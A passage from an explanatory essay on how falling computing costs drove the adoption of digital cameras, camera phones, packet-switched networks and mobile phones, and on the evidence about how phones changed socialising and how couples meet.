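Steve Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera in 1975. It was the size of a toaster, recorded pictures on a cassette tape and had 10,000 black-and-white pixels. Managers asked when consumers might want one. As Sasson recalls in PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, Kodak's research laboratory told him that matching the worst consumer film in colour would take 2 million pixels. He applied Moore's law and answered 15 to 20 years. That 200-fold increase in pixels takes between seven and eight doublings, or about 15 years if each takes two years. Kodak launched its first digital camera 18 years later, and Sasson calls the prediction lucky.

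Consumers had to wait longer for a good digital camera they could afford. In *I've Shot My Last Roll of Film* (Microprocessor Report, 1999), the columnist Michael Slater wrote that his two-megapixel Nikon cost $1,000, or about $1,400 with a bigger memory card, a card reader and rechargeable batteries. A film camera that took better pictures cost $200, plus $10 to $15 a roll for film, processing and printing. Slater predicted that digital photography would take off in a few years, when cameras like his cost perhaps $250.

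The price of a two-megapixel digital camera fell from $600 in 2000 to between $200 and $400 a year later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Digital cameras* (2001). MIT Technology Review (2001) reported that 64-megabyte memory cards cost $50 to $100 in mid-2001. The table uses the middle of each range for 2001. Buyers that year could connect the camera to a computer by cable, so they didn't need a card reader.

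| | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | $1,000 | $300 |
| Memory card | $250 | $75 |
| Whole package | about $1,400 | about $375 |
| Extra cost compared with a $200 film camera | $1,200 | $175 |
| Rolls of film needed to recover the extra cost | 80–120 | 12–18 |

A family that used six rolls of film a year would have needed 13 to 20 years to recover the extra cost of a digital camera in 1999, but only two or three years in 2001. The payback time fell by about 85 percent, more than the 70 percent fall in the camera's price, because it depends on how much more the digital camera cost than a film camera. These estimates leave out the cost of printing digital pictures and assume that the family already had a computer.

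Ownership of digital cameras rose much as Slater expected. In a 1999 survey reported by TWICE, a trade magazine, 4.4 percent of US households had bought one. Analysts expected 12 percent to own one by the end of 2001. The figure was 41 percent in 2004, according to Reviewed's *PMA publishes annual review and projections* (2005), and more than 75 percent by 2008, according to HispanicAd's *Kids & Income have greatest influence on household ownership of Cameras* (2008). In 2002, film cameras still outsold digital ones in the US by 14.2 million to 9 million. Digital Imaging Reporter's *Print Behavior Continues to Change; Digicams Sales Holding Steady* dates the crossover to 2003 and gives 2007 sales projections of about 23 million digital cameras and 2 million film cameras.

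The average price of a digital camera fell more slowly, by about 10 percent a year, though the cameras also got much better. It went from 44,800 yen in 1999 to 12,600 yen in 2011, according to CEIC's *Japan Shipment* data.

The threshold model predicts this pattern, but many new products spread slowly and then quickly because people copy their friends. Slater's forecast is better evidence for the model because he named a price in advance, and ownership began to climb steeply at about the time cameras reached it.

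### Pictures that weren't worth film

The price below which a picture is worth taking varies from picture to picture. At $10 to $15 for a roll of 24 or 36 exposures, a film photograph cost between 28 and 63 cents. A digital camera's owner could take another picture for almost nothing as long as there was space on the card.

Storage was expensive at first. Slater's $250 card held 160 pictures, or $1.56 each, although he could erase them and reuse the card. *Market Trends—USB Flash Drives, Worldwide, 2001–2010* gives prices for USB flash drives, which use the same kind of memory. At those prices, storing a picture of the same size cost about 32 cents in 2001 and 3 cents in 2005. In six years, the cost of storing one picture fell from several times the price of a film photograph to a tenth of that price or less.

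Even in 1999, Slater called the experience "qualitatively different". He took a long series of shots, checked them on the camera's screen and deleted all but the best. Others started photographing things that they would never have put on film, where each picture cost 40 cents and took time to process. Jennifer Mann, a user in Massachusetts who spoke to the Christian Science Monitor, took pictures in a furniture shop and e-mailed them to her mother to ask what to buy. She also photographed order forms for wedding suits and sent them to groomsmen who hadn't dealt with theirs.

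Kodak estimated that people took 80 billion photographs worldwide in 2000, according to ArtsJournal. PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) estimates 2.1 trillion for 2025, about 26 times as many. Both figures are rough, but the increase is too large to be a counting error. Many of the extra pictures are notes and messages rather than souvenirs. By 2024, people took 94 percent of all photographs with phones.

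### From camera to camera phone

Early digital cameras used a sensor called a charge-coupled device, or CCD. *Camera-on-a-Chip* (Fossum, 2013) compares a CCD to a field of people who collect rain in buckets and pass the water from one to the next until it reaches a corner, where someone measures it. A CCD moves the charge from each pixel in this way, often thousands of times. This requires high voltages, a special manufacturing process and a lot of power; old CCD camcorders had batteries the size of small bricks.

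Fossum's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted smaller cameras for spacecraft. By 1993 it had made a sensor that amplifies the signal inside each pixel, so the charge doesn't have to travel across the chip as it does in a CCD, the older type of sensor. Ordinary chip factories could make the new sensor using CMOS, the standard way to make processors and memory, and put nearly all of the camera's other electronics on the same chip. In 1994 Fossum predicted a cost of $10 per megapixel, a fifth of what a CCD cost. By 2013 the price was about $1.

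Engineers had proposed amplifying the signal inside each pixel in the 1960s, but the transistors of the time were too unstable. Decades of work on ordinary chips solved that problem, so Moore's law helped make the camera phone possible. The phone also needed a new sensor design that used less power, which many specialists doubted was worth pursuing. In 1995 Fossum suggested to a reporter that the sensor could be used in portable video phones, but he had no idea that phones would become its main use. NASA now puts production of CMOS sensors at about seven billion a year.

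A phone already had a processor, a screen, memory and a battery, so adding a camera cost little more than the sensor and lens. The industry underestimated the effect of adding one. *Digital Cameras Remain Primary Picture Taking Device* (ecoustics, 2005) reports a 2005 finding by the Consumer Electronics Association that 91 percent of digital camera owners considered their digital camera their main camera. The association concluded that phones were unlikely to replace digital cameras. But its survey measured only how people used the phones of 2005, so it was a poor guide to how they would use better ones.

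Phones didn't need to match the quality of cameras to compete with them. In a 2010 survey, 61 percent of US households had a camera phone, most with sensors of between 2 and 3.9 megapixels. According to Digital Imaging Reporter, 59 percent of users said they took pictures with the phone because they had no other camera with them. Shipments of cameras with built-in lenses, the kind most casual photographers used, fell from almost 109 million in 2010 to 1.7 million in 2023, according to RedShark News' *The long patient rise and dramatic sudden fall in camera sales*. They recovered slightly to 2.4 million in 2025, as Digital Camera World's *The compact camera came back from the dead* reports.

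Bell had written that "generality always wins", meaning that general-purpose computers take over the work of specialised ones. The camera phone fits that rule better than the rule about price. A smartphone often costs more than a compact camera, but people who already have the phone pay nothing extra for its camera.

### When computing is not the obstacle

In the threshold model, cheaper computing lowers only c. If the other costs, H, exceed the value of a use, that use isn't worthwhile even when computation is free.

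Wireless sensors, the $10 class that Bell forecast for the 2010s, are an example. Buildings already had wired sensors for heating and security, but the wiring alone could cost more than $100 per sensor. Radio removed that cost. Bell's slides list reliability and power consumption as the remaining obstacles. Cheaper chips do little to reduce the work of changing batteries.

Bell therefore adds the condition that all the parts of a computer system must improve at comparable rates. In his slides, telephone lines fail this condition because their speed grows by 14 percent a year while processors improve by 60 percent. At those rates, after ten years a line is less than four times as fast and a processor is about 110 times as fast, so uses that depend on sending data over the line have hardly become easier.

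Displays and printers held back digital photography. Slater could barely read his camera's menus in bright sunlight. In 2001 a set of ink cartridges cost about $30 and a sheet of photo paper up to $1, and one analyst said people printed only 15 percent of their digital pictures. Moore's law didn't make ink cheaper. Most people looked at their pictures on screens instead, which is partly why digital photography didn't simply reproduce the family album.

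Software can limit the use of computers even when the hardware is cheap enough. The home computers of the 1970s were mostly incompatible with each other and hard to use. *Better Future through AI* (Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues, 2019) credits the wider spread of computing to the open design of IBM's 1981 PC, which other companies could copy, and then to graphical interfaces such as the Macintosh's. According to Bell, IBM delayed the PC's progress by a decade by choosing a processor that could address only one megabyte of memory.

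Institutions can take even longer to change. Digital storage became cheaper than paper in 1996, according to a 2003 article quoted in Infostory's *Storing and Moving Paper* (2011). Fifteen years later, Keir Starmer, then the chief prosecutor for England and Wales, said that vans and lorries were still moving huge amounts of legal paper around the country every day. Courts and lawyers had to agree on a common electronic file before any of them could stop using paper.

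People's attention stays limited even as computing gets cheaper. Bell calculated that one terabyte could hold 65 years of a person's e-mails, web pages, books and photographs, along with eight hours of sound a day. A terabyte is now an ordinary amount of storage, but few people record their lives like this, partly because of privacy and partly because listening to a day's recording takes eight hours. Software that transcribes and searches speech can reduce that time, so more computing sometimes saves attention, but only after somebody has written a program that does the job well.

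## How computers became a means of communication

Most computers of the 1960s did clerical work or scientific calculation. *The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968) called the routine part of this work "informational housekeeping". Its examples include payrolls, bank balances and the orbits of spacecraft. The paper argued that computers would matter more as a means of communication. Licklider and Taylor both ran computing research at the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in the 1960s, so they could fund work on the idea.

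Licklider and Taylor had just been to a project meeting held through a computer. Six screens stood in the middle of the tables, and anyone could move a pointer on all of them with a mouse. Speakers called up the files behind their talks whenever somebody wanted a detail. Licklider and Taylor thought the group did a week's work in two days. That is the impression of two enthusiasts, and everybody was in the same room. But the meeting differed in kind as well as speed, because people worked on shared material instead of making speeches at each other.

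At the time there were perhaps half a dozen such communities, each built around one large computer that served 20 to 30 people at once. Together they had about a thousand users.

### What an hour online cost

Licklider and Taylor estimated that communicating by computer would cost each user just under $11 an hour if people used their consoles (terminals) and personal files for 160 hours a month. A more realistic user would need them for a quarter of that time, which makes each hour of console and storage four times as expensive and raises the total to about $16. An hour in Washington on a day trip from Boston also cost $16, counting $64 in fares and four hours of travelling time.

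They expected the cost of processing and storage to keep halving every two years, as it had for two decades. The right-hand column applies three halvings and keeps everything else the same.

| Cost per user-hour | 1968 | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Console | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Processing | $5.00 | $0.63 |
| Storage | $2.80 | $0.35 |
| Transmission | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Software | $1.00 | $1.00 |
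| Total | $15.80 | $8.98 |

The cost of processing falls below 65 cents, but the total falls only to about $9, of which $7 is for consoles and transmission. Another six years of halving would save only 85 cents. Even if processing and storage were free, the total would still be $8. The costs that fall slowest limit how far the total can fall, a constraint similar to Amdahl's law for processor cores.

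Licklider and Taylor worried most about transmission, which they expected to become the largest cost within six years. In the table the console costs more, but only because it sits idle three-quarters of the time. With full use, the total would be $5.70, and transmission would make up more than half of it. Consoles were expensive because nobody mass-produced them, and nobody did so because few people would buy them at that price. Mass production could lower the price of consoles, but there was no similar solution in sight for transmission. Even satellites had cut its cost by less than half.

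### Circuits and packets

Telephone companies sold computer users a service designed for speech. Telephone calls use circuit switching, which *On Communications and Networks* (Kleinrock, 1976) describes. A signal travels from the caller towards the destination and reserves one line after another. When the path is complete, a return signal indicates that the caller can begin. The call then holds the whole path until the caller hangs up, even if nobody is speaking.

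People talk for much of a phone call, so little of the line's capacity goes to waste. But someone at a terminal uses the line only in bursts, typing a command, then waiting for the answer and thinking about it. Lawrence Roberts, who led the development of ARPA's computer network, the ARPANET, wrote in *Data by the Packet* (IEEE Spectrum, 1974) that computers needed peak data rates 10 to 100 times their average rate. A line fast enough for the peaks is therefore idle 90 to 99 percent of the time.

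Packet switching lets many users share a line. On the ARPANET, which began operating in 1969, a computer handed each message to a small switching computer next to it. The switch cut the message into packets of about 1,000 bits, labelled each with its destination and sent each along whichever line currently looked fastest. The next switch stored the packet, checked it for errors, confirmed that it had arrived and chose a line for the next leg. If no confirmation came within an eighth of a second, the previous switch sent the packet again. The last switch put the message back together. The network didn't reserve a path for each message, so other users' packets could travel on the same lines.

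Cutting up messages also makes them arrive sooner. Suppose a message of 8,000 bits has to cross four lines that each carry 50,000 bits a second. Sent whole, it takes 0.16 seconds per line, or 0.64 seconds altogether, because each switch must receive all of it before passing it on. If the sender cuts it into eight equal packets, the first arrives after 0.08 seconds and the other seven follow at intervals of 0.02 seconds, so the message is complete after 0.22 seconds, ignoring queues.

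Sharing a line works because people rarely all send at once. In *Principles and Lessons in Packet Communications* (1978), Kleinrock attributes this to the law of large numbers, which makes the combined demand of many irregular users fairly smooth. Suppose each user sends a tenth of the time, at random, and the shared line must be fast enough 99.9 percent of the time. Ten users need half the capacity that separate lines would require, a hundred need a fifth, and 10,000 need only about 11 percent. Carrying traffic on a large network therefore costs less per user than on a small one.

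### When sharing a line began to pay

Packet switching saves line capacity but needs a computer at every junction to handle every packet. According to Roberts's estimates, published in IEEE Spectrum, the price of line capacity was falling tenfold every 22 years and the price of computing tenfold every five. In 1970, the switching needed to move a million bits across 1,200 miles cost about 17 cents, and a cheaper machine was about to bring that down to 3 cents.

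The table compares sharing a network with using a dedicated line, for a user whose peak rate is ten times the average. The switching cost for 1960 is an extrapolation of Roberts's trend, because nobody had built a packet-switched network by then. The table gives ranges because one long line costs 20 to 50 percent less than the chain of shorter lines that a packet crosses.

| Cost of a million bits over 1,200 miles | 1960 | 1970 | 1974 |
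|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated line, one-tenth used | $5–8 | $1.70–2.60 | $1.70–2.60 |
| Shared lines, fully used | $1.00 | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Switching computers | about $17 | $0.17 | $0.03 |
| Shared lines plus switching | about $18 | $0.50 | $0.36 |

Roberts found that the cost curves for lines and switching crossed in 1969, the year the ARPANET started. In a retrospective, *The ARPANET & Computer Networks* (1995), he also says that packet switching became cheaper than circuit switching in about 1969, but his figures suggest that this happened earlier. Sharing a line saves money once the computing costs less than the idle capacity it saves, which happened around 1965 for the user in the table and sooner for someone with burstier traffic. However, the estimates assume busy lines, and in 1973 the ARPANET was using only a fifth of its capacity. The exact year is uncertain, but switching clearly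 fell from nearly all of the cost to less than a tenth of it.

The trends were visible in the mid-1960s, but Roberts admits that he did this analysis of the timing only after the network worked. Cost wasn't the only motive. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, who described a similar network in 1964, wanted one that would survive an attack. Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory arrived at the idea independently in 1965 and coined the word "packet".

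Many communications engineers reacted to packet switching with anger. Roberts thinks they had built their knowledge on the assumption that computing was expensive, and found it hard to start again. When ARPA asked for bids to build the switches in 1968, the two largest computer companies it approached declined because they had no minicomputer cheap enough. The winner, Bolt Beranek and Newman, used a Honeywell minicomputer, so the ARPANET depended on a class of computer that had hardly existed ten years earlier.

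### Mail on the ARPANET

ARPA built the network mainly to share computers. In March 1973, its users were spending $2 million a year on distant machines, and Roberts estimated that equivalent local computing would have cost them $6 million. The estimated saving of $4 million was slightly more than the network's annual cost of $3.5 million. The University of Illinois, for example, gave up a leased computer and used a bigger one in San Diego.

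This benefit ended once Roberts did all his own work on microcomputers, because he could no longer save money by using somebody else's machine. Cheap computing had made the network affordable, but it later removed most of the original reason for having one.

People kept using the network to write to each other. Roberts's 1967 plan had listed a message service among five purposes, but in its report on the project, Bolt Beranek and Newman still called network mail the "largest single surprise" and expected it to spread rapidly across the country. The company had reason to praise its own network, but no special reason to single out mail. Letters took days, a phone call required both people to be free at the same time, and reaching ten people quickly by phone was practically impossible. The report also found that research groups in different places now worked together much more easily, and suggested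 that this social effect might prove to be the network's largest.

### Phones that calculate

Mobile telephones needed more computing than the ARPANET, and it had to fit in a pocket. In 1947, engineers at Bell Labs proposed dividing a city into cells, each with its own radio mast, so that cells some distance apart could use the same frequencies for different calls. The network has to track every phone and move the call to a new frequency when the caller drives into the next cell. The first commercial service in the United States did not open until 1983, using microprocessors in the phones and computers in the exchanges.

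Those first networks sent speech as a continuously varying radio signal, whereas digital networks send it as numbers. GSM, a European digital standard, came into commercial use in Finland in 1991. A digital landline measures the voice 8,000 times a second and uses 8 bits for each measurement, or 64,000 bits a second. A GSM phone needs only 13,000 bits a second because its processor compresses the speech. Fifty times a second, the processor calculates the settings of a filter that imitates the speaker's throat and mouth, and a short description of the sound to put through it. The phone sends these as 260 bits, which the receiving phone uses to reconstruct the voice.

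The phone then almost doubles the number of bits by adding extra ones that let the receiver correct errors caused by interference. A GSM call ends up using about as much radio spectrum as an analogue one, but the network can carry more calls because digital phones tolerate more interference, which allows cells that use the same frequencies to be closer together. If the network divides its channels among four neighbouring cells instead of seven, each cell can carry 75 percent more calls.

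Compressing speech in this way takes a few million operations a second. The fastest computer of 1964, the CDC 6600, ran at about that speed and cost millions of dollars. By 1991 a battery-powered chip could do the same work. The phone therefore depended on the fall in energy per calculation as much as on the fall in price.

Later generations of mobile phones need far more computation. A 4G phone receives data on up to 1,200 narrow frequencies at once and separates them with a fast Fourier transform, a quick method for finding which frequencies make up a signal. On the widest standard channel, the phone transforms 2,048 samples of the signal 14,000 times a second. Each transform takes 1,024 × 11 = 11,264 basic steps, so the phone performs about 160 million steps a second for each antenna. Engineers suggested using this transform for radio in 1971.

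Error correction also had to wait. Robert Gallager of MIT described an excellent family of codes in the early 1960s, but decoding them took too much computing, and engineers largely ignored them until the 1990s. 5G phones now use them. In both cases the mathematics existed decades before chips made it practical, so here the missing part was cheaper transistors. A smartphone combines this radio with a general-purpose computer, so its owner can add new ways to communicate by installing software.

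### Spectrum, fibre and standards

Better chips cannot increase the capacity of a radio channel without limit. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the highest rate at which a channel can carry data without errors is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the channel, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. A channel 20 megahertz wide with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry at most 80 million bits a second. Doubling the signal power raises this only to 99 million. Doubling the width at the same ratio of signal to noise raises it to 160 million. Computing helps a phone get close to the limit, but going beyond it takes more spectrum, more antennas or smaller cells.

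Governments decide who may use which frequencies, and they can be slow. The US regulator did not set aside a large block for cellular phones until the 1970s, which partly explains the 36 years between the idea and the service. Smaller cells need more masts, which don't follow Moore's law either.

Optical fibre removed the bottleneck that worried Licklider and Taylor, at least over long distances. Roberts had expected satellites to do this. He estimated from the first few generations that satellite costs fell tenfold every 6.7 years, though he called the estimate crude. Kleinrock, writing two years later, gave fibre one hopeful sentence. In 1970 the best fibre lost 99 percent of its light within a kilometre. Modern fibre loses half its light over 15 kilometres, mainly because manufacturers learned to make purer glass. The first transatlantic fibre cable, in 1988, carried about 560 million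 bits a second. A cable that opened in 2018 was designed for 160 trillion, a doubling about every 20 months. Fibre kept up with chips, but largely through better glass and lasers, so the transistor alone does not explain how computers became a means of communication.

Networks also need a common standard for exchanging data. By 1975, public packet networks were under construction in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Japan. Without a common standard, a computer would have needed a different connection for each country. The operators agreed on one, called X.25, in March 1976. Roberts attributes this unusual speed to the fact that they worked in separate countries, so each gained from the others' networks and lost nothing to them. In 1983 the ARPANET adopted the internet protocols, which let different kinds of network pass packets to each other.

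In the 1980s Western Europe had several incompatible analogue mobile phone systems, and a phone from one country often did not work in the next. In 1987 operators from 13 countries agreed to build a shared system, GSM. Manufacturers could then sell the same phone across the continent and spread the cost of designing its chips over many more customers.

Industries can still take decades to act on a change in costs. In 1982 Roberts calculated that sending speech in packets had become cheaper in 1978 than giving each call its own circuit. He later guessed that the industry might take ten to fifteen years to notice. Mobile operators began moving ordinary calls to packets in 2012.

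### How much a network is worth

A communication service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. The best-known formula for this effect comes from Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers within a building. A network of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If every pair is worth the same amount, the network's value grows roughly as the square of n, while the cost of connecting people grows only in proportion to n.

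Metcalfe (2006), in *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, traces the law to a slide he used around 1980 to persuade customers to build bigger networks. He writes the value as A × N² and the cost as C × N, so a network begins to pay when

N = C / A

Metcalfe sold his first Ethernet card for $5,000 in 1980. By 1982 the price was $1,000. If each user adds $50 of value for every other user, the critical size at which a network becomes worthwhile falls from 100 people to 20 in those two years. Metcalfe reasons that if Moore's law halves the cost of a connection every two years, it also halves the critical size.

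The weak point of Metcalfe's law is its assumption that all pairs of users are equally valuable. Most people care a great deal about a few contacts and hardly at all about millions of others. *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (Odlyzko and Tilly, 2005) assumes instead that a person's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total value of one person's contacts, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, then grows like the logarithm of the number of users, n, so the whole network is worth about n log n. When a network grows from a thousand users to a million, Metcalfe's law implies that its value rises a millionfold and each user's benefit a thousandfold. Under the n log n formula, the network's value rises only about two-thousandfold and each user's benefit doubles.

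Odlyzko and Tilly also point out that operators of large networks often refuse to connect to small ones, or demand payment. Under Metcalfe's law, both networks gain equally from connecting, whatever their sizes, so the large network's operator should be eager to connect. The n log n formula fits the operators' behavior better. Under it, if a network of a million users connects to one of 10,000, the small network gains more than four times as much as the large one.

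*Metcalfe's law is wrong* (Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly, 2006) repeated the attack a year later. Metcalfe replied that nobody had fitted either formula to real networks, a fair point that applied equally to his own. *Metcalfe's Law*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that data from Facebook and its Chinese counterpart Tencent have since supported him. But a company's revenue or market value is an imperfect measure of what a network is worth to its users. Facebook also improved its service and advertising as it grew, which alone would have made revenue rise faster than the number of users. The square law may be about right for a network within one office, but it is probably too generous for very large networks, where another million strangers add little value for anyone.

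Cheaper connections make a network easier to start under both Metcalfe's formula and the n log n formula. Under the n log n formula, the critical size is the N at which log N equals the cost of a connection divided by a constant. Halving the cost then reduces the critical size to its square root, for example from 10,000 people to 100, so cheaper connections would help even more than Metcalfe thought.

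### Why adoption stalls and then surges

These formulas add up the value for everyone, but people decide for themselves whether to join. Suppose the keenest person in a town would pay $100 a month for a network that everyone else was on, and the least keen would pay nothing, with the rest spread evenly in between. If only half the town has joined, the network is worth half as much to each of them. When a share x of the town has joined, keenest first, the last person to join values it at

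$100 × x × (1 − x)

At a price of $16 a month, this person breaks even when x is 20 percent and again when x is 80 percent. The lower figure is the critical mass. The table shows what happens if people decide each month by looking at last month's membership.

| Month | Starting at 19% | Starting at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 24% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 51% |
| 4 | 0% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 77% |
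| 6 | 0% | 79% |

The price and the townspeople are the same in both columns, but a small difference at the start determines whether the network fails or reaches four-fifths of the town.

A slow fall in price can have the same effect. If employers pay to connect the keenest 15 percent whatever the price, nobody else joins at any price above $12.75, so membership doesn't change as the price drops from $25 to $13. Just below $12.75 the next person joins, which makes the network worth joining for somebody slightly less keen, and so on until membership reaches about 85 percent. With ordinary goods, use jumps suddenly only if many people have similar price thresholds. Here the thresholds depend on how many others have joined, so use can jump even though people's interest is spread evenly.

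The model leaves out that people can look ahead, and that they mostly want to reach particular friends and colleagues. A family or an office can be a critical mass by itself. That makes real networks easier to start than the one in the table, and helps explain why many spread group by group.

The networks that succeeded usually had some way around the problem of attracting their first users. ARPA funded both the ARPANET and its first users, and for a long time it gave them the service free. Those users already had terminals for their other work, so sending mail cost them almost nothing extra. In the 1980s the French telephone company got around the shortage of cheap terminals by giving away millions of small ones, called Minitels. Mobile phones could call every landline from the start, so buyers didn't have to wait for their friends to get one.

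Messaging apps started from an even better position, because their users had already paid for a phone and a data connection, and the phone contained a list of the people they wanted to reach. Joining took a few minutes. The cost per user, C in Metcalfe's formula, had fallen close to zero, so many small networks could start, and a group of friends could easily leave one for another.

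## How communication changed, and the evidence on what caused it

As phones and data connections became cheap, most people in the world got them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people used the internet in 2026. That is 76 percent of the world's population, up from 74 percent a year earlier. Among people aged ten and over, 84 percent own a mobile phone.

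| | More connected group | Less connected group |
|---|---|---|
| Income of country | high: 93% online | low: 32% |
| Place | urban: 82% | rural: 63% |
| Age | 15 to 24: 86% | everyone else: 74% |
| Sex | men: 79% | women: 74% |

Two billion people, or 24 percent of the world's population, are still offline. Networks of at least the third generation (3G), the first fast enough for ordinary web use, cover 97 percent of the population. At most 3 percent of people therefore lack such coverage, so at least seven-eighths of those offline live where a phone could connect. Price keeps many of them offline. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2 percent of average income in the median country, but 6.1 percent in the median least developed country. Internet use also requires a handset, electricity and some skill.

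In the United States, almost everyone who is likely to get a smartphone already has one. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), ownership among adults rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 91 percent in 2024 and has stayed there since. Phones have kept improving, but with ownership flat, any further effect on communication has to come from what people do with them.

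Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson (2026) report in *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* that a quarter of American adults, and 42 percent of those under 30, say they are on their phones "almost constantly". In YouGov's *Technology Usage* (2026), 71 percent said they often use texting or messaging apps, and 85 percent said they often use e-mail, the service that surprised the builders of the ARPANET. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 71 percent of adults use Facebook and 32 percent use WhatsApp.

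People have mixed feelings about their phones. In the survey by Bishop and colleagues, 51 percent said their phone helps them feel connected to others and 12 percent said it hurts. For sleep, 5 percent said it helps and 41 percent said it hurts. Just over half thought they spent too much time on their phone. Of those who had tried to cut back in the past year, only a quarter called the attempt very successful.

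### Less time in the same room

While phones spread, Americans saw less of each other. The best record is the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people to go through the previous day activity by activity. The average person spent 35 minutes a day socialising in 2025, down from 41 in 2015 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *American Time Use Survey*, 2026). *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) puts the figure twenty years ago at 45 minutes. The fall was steepest among 15- to 24-year-olds, from an hour to 35 minutes.

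These averages include people who didn't socialise at all that day. The share of people who socialised on a given day fell from 38 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2025. Dividing the average minutes by these shares gives about 108 minutes per socialising person in 2015 and 117 in 2025, so people socialise on fewer days, but for at least as long when they do.

The sociologist Neal Caren analyzed 243,095 of these diaries hour by hour, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The End of Friday Nights with Friends* (2026). In the early 2000s, time with friends peaked on Fridays and Saturdays. It has since fallen by more than half overall, and Friday now looks like an ordinary weeknight.

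*A twenty-first century of solitude?* (Atalay, 2024) used the same survey to measure who people spent their time with. Excluding work, sleep and washing, adults spent 43.5 percent of their time alone in 2003, 48.7 percent in 2019 and 49.7 percent in 2022. The share they spent with people from other households fell from 21.9 to 14.3 percent. Someone talking to a friend on the phone counts as alone, so these figures measure physical company rather than contact.

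European surveys asked about both. The table, from the OECD's *Trends in social connections*, covers 21 countries.

| Share of people who do this daily | 2006 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See friends in person | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| See family from other households | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Contact friends by phone, message or letter | 24% | 26% | 28% |
| Contact family by phone, message or letter | 23% | 26% | 29% |

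Remote contact with friends rose by less than half as much as meetings fell. It may have replaced more of the lost meetings than this suggests, because a person who sends fifty messages a day is counted the same as one who sends a single message. But the trend among young people is hard to explain if messages simply replaced meetings. The share of 16- to 24-year-olds who saw friends daily fell from 53 percent in 2006 to 44 percent in 2015 and by another 8 points by 2022, yet daily remote contact did not rise after 2015.

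There are good reasons to doubt that phones caused the whole decline. Pandey lists other possible causes, including remote work, food delivery, bigger homes and the closing of churches, libraries and cafés. Time alone had also been growing long before smartphones. Atalay finds that it rose by about 4 percentage points in the 38 years from 1965 to 2003, though it then rose faster, by 5 points in 16 years. Demographic change and online socialising each explain part of the recent rise, but a substantial part remains when he accounts for both.

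Between 2003 and 2019, time alone rose by 6 percentage points among people who had never been to college, but by only 1.3 points among graduates. Graduates are more likely to own smartphones, so owning one can't be the main explanation. The two groups may use their phones differently, but people spent much of the extra time alone watching television at home.

The diaries also miss some phone use because they record only a person's main activity. An hour of messaging in front of the television counts as television, and people who sit together and look at their phones count as socialising.

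People spend less time together, but it isn't clear that they have fewer friends or that severe loneliness has risen much. *Research shows people aren't lonelier*, from the University of Kansas, describes a 2025 survey of more than 2,000 people. The survey's organisers think people see their friends less but don't necessarily have fewer of them. In Europe, the share of people who felt lonely most or all of the time was 5.7 percent in 2018 and 5.8 percent in 2022. The share who never felt lonely fell from 59 to 51 percent, but the pandemic came between those years.

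One poll contradicts the diaries. Gallup found that 18- to 34-year-olds spent 11.4 hours a week with friends in 2004 and 11.2 in 2025, according to Nightingale's *16% of Americans spend no time with their friends*. The 2025 figure averages two questions, only one of which specified time "in person". Young people may well count online games as time with friends, in which case they spend about as much time with friends as before, but less of it in person.

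### Meeting strangers

The clearest change is in how couples meet. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) combined a 2017 survey of a representative sample of American adults with a similar survey from 2009. Almost no heterosexual couples who met before 1995 met online, compared with 22 percent of those who met in 2009 and 39 percent of those who met in 2017. Around 2013, meeting online overtook meeting through friends, which had been the most common way to meet since the Second World War.

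The rise began in about 1995 with graphical web browsers, levelled off between 2005 and 2010, and resumed as smartphones spread. Phone apps account for at least half of the growth after 2010. An app can suggest people nearby, and its users can check it at any time of day.

Rosenfeld and his co-authors tested whether the internet was replacing friends and family in introducing couples or just giving them a new way to do it, such as Facebook. Of the couples who met online, 89 percent had been complete strangers. A third person had helped in only 3.7 percent of cases, down from 11.2 percent in the 2009 survey. Earlier research had found that communication technology mostly helps people reach those they already know. The landline telephone, for example, made it easier to keep up with relatives out of town but hardly changed who talked to whom.

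This is a qualitative change, because the internet took over from friends and family as a way to meet partners. A friend may know a handful of single people, while a dating service lists millions. The difference matters most to people whose possible partners are rare, and about 65 percent of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online. In Noahpinion's *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (2023), the economist Noah Smith uses the same point to distinguish digital technology from television, which also made people stare at screens but gave them no way to form relationships.

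More recent figures are higher, though they come second-hand. Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows* reports that, in a later round of the same survey, more than half of the couples who met in 2021 did so online and a little over 20 percent met in a bar or restaurant. These groups probably overlap, because Rosenfeld's team found that the apparent revival of bars came entirely from couples who had first met online. Global Dating Insights' *Online Dating Expands Global Reach, Half of Couples Now Meet Online* describes a survey of 6,600 people in 50 countries in which nearly one in five relationships had begun online, as had close to half of those formed after 2023.

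It is less clear whether these couples are worse off. In the 50-country survey, people who had met online were slightly less satisfied on average. In the United States, Rosenfeld found no effect on relationship quality or break-up rates. People who look for partners online may differ from those who don't, so even a reliable gap in satisfaction would not show that meeting online caused it.

### Fish, grain and money

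People can report how they met their partners, but not how many friends they would have seen without phones. To find out what a technology caused, economists look for places that got it earlier than similar places, for reasons largely unrelated to the outcome they are studying. They then compare how much the early and late places changed.

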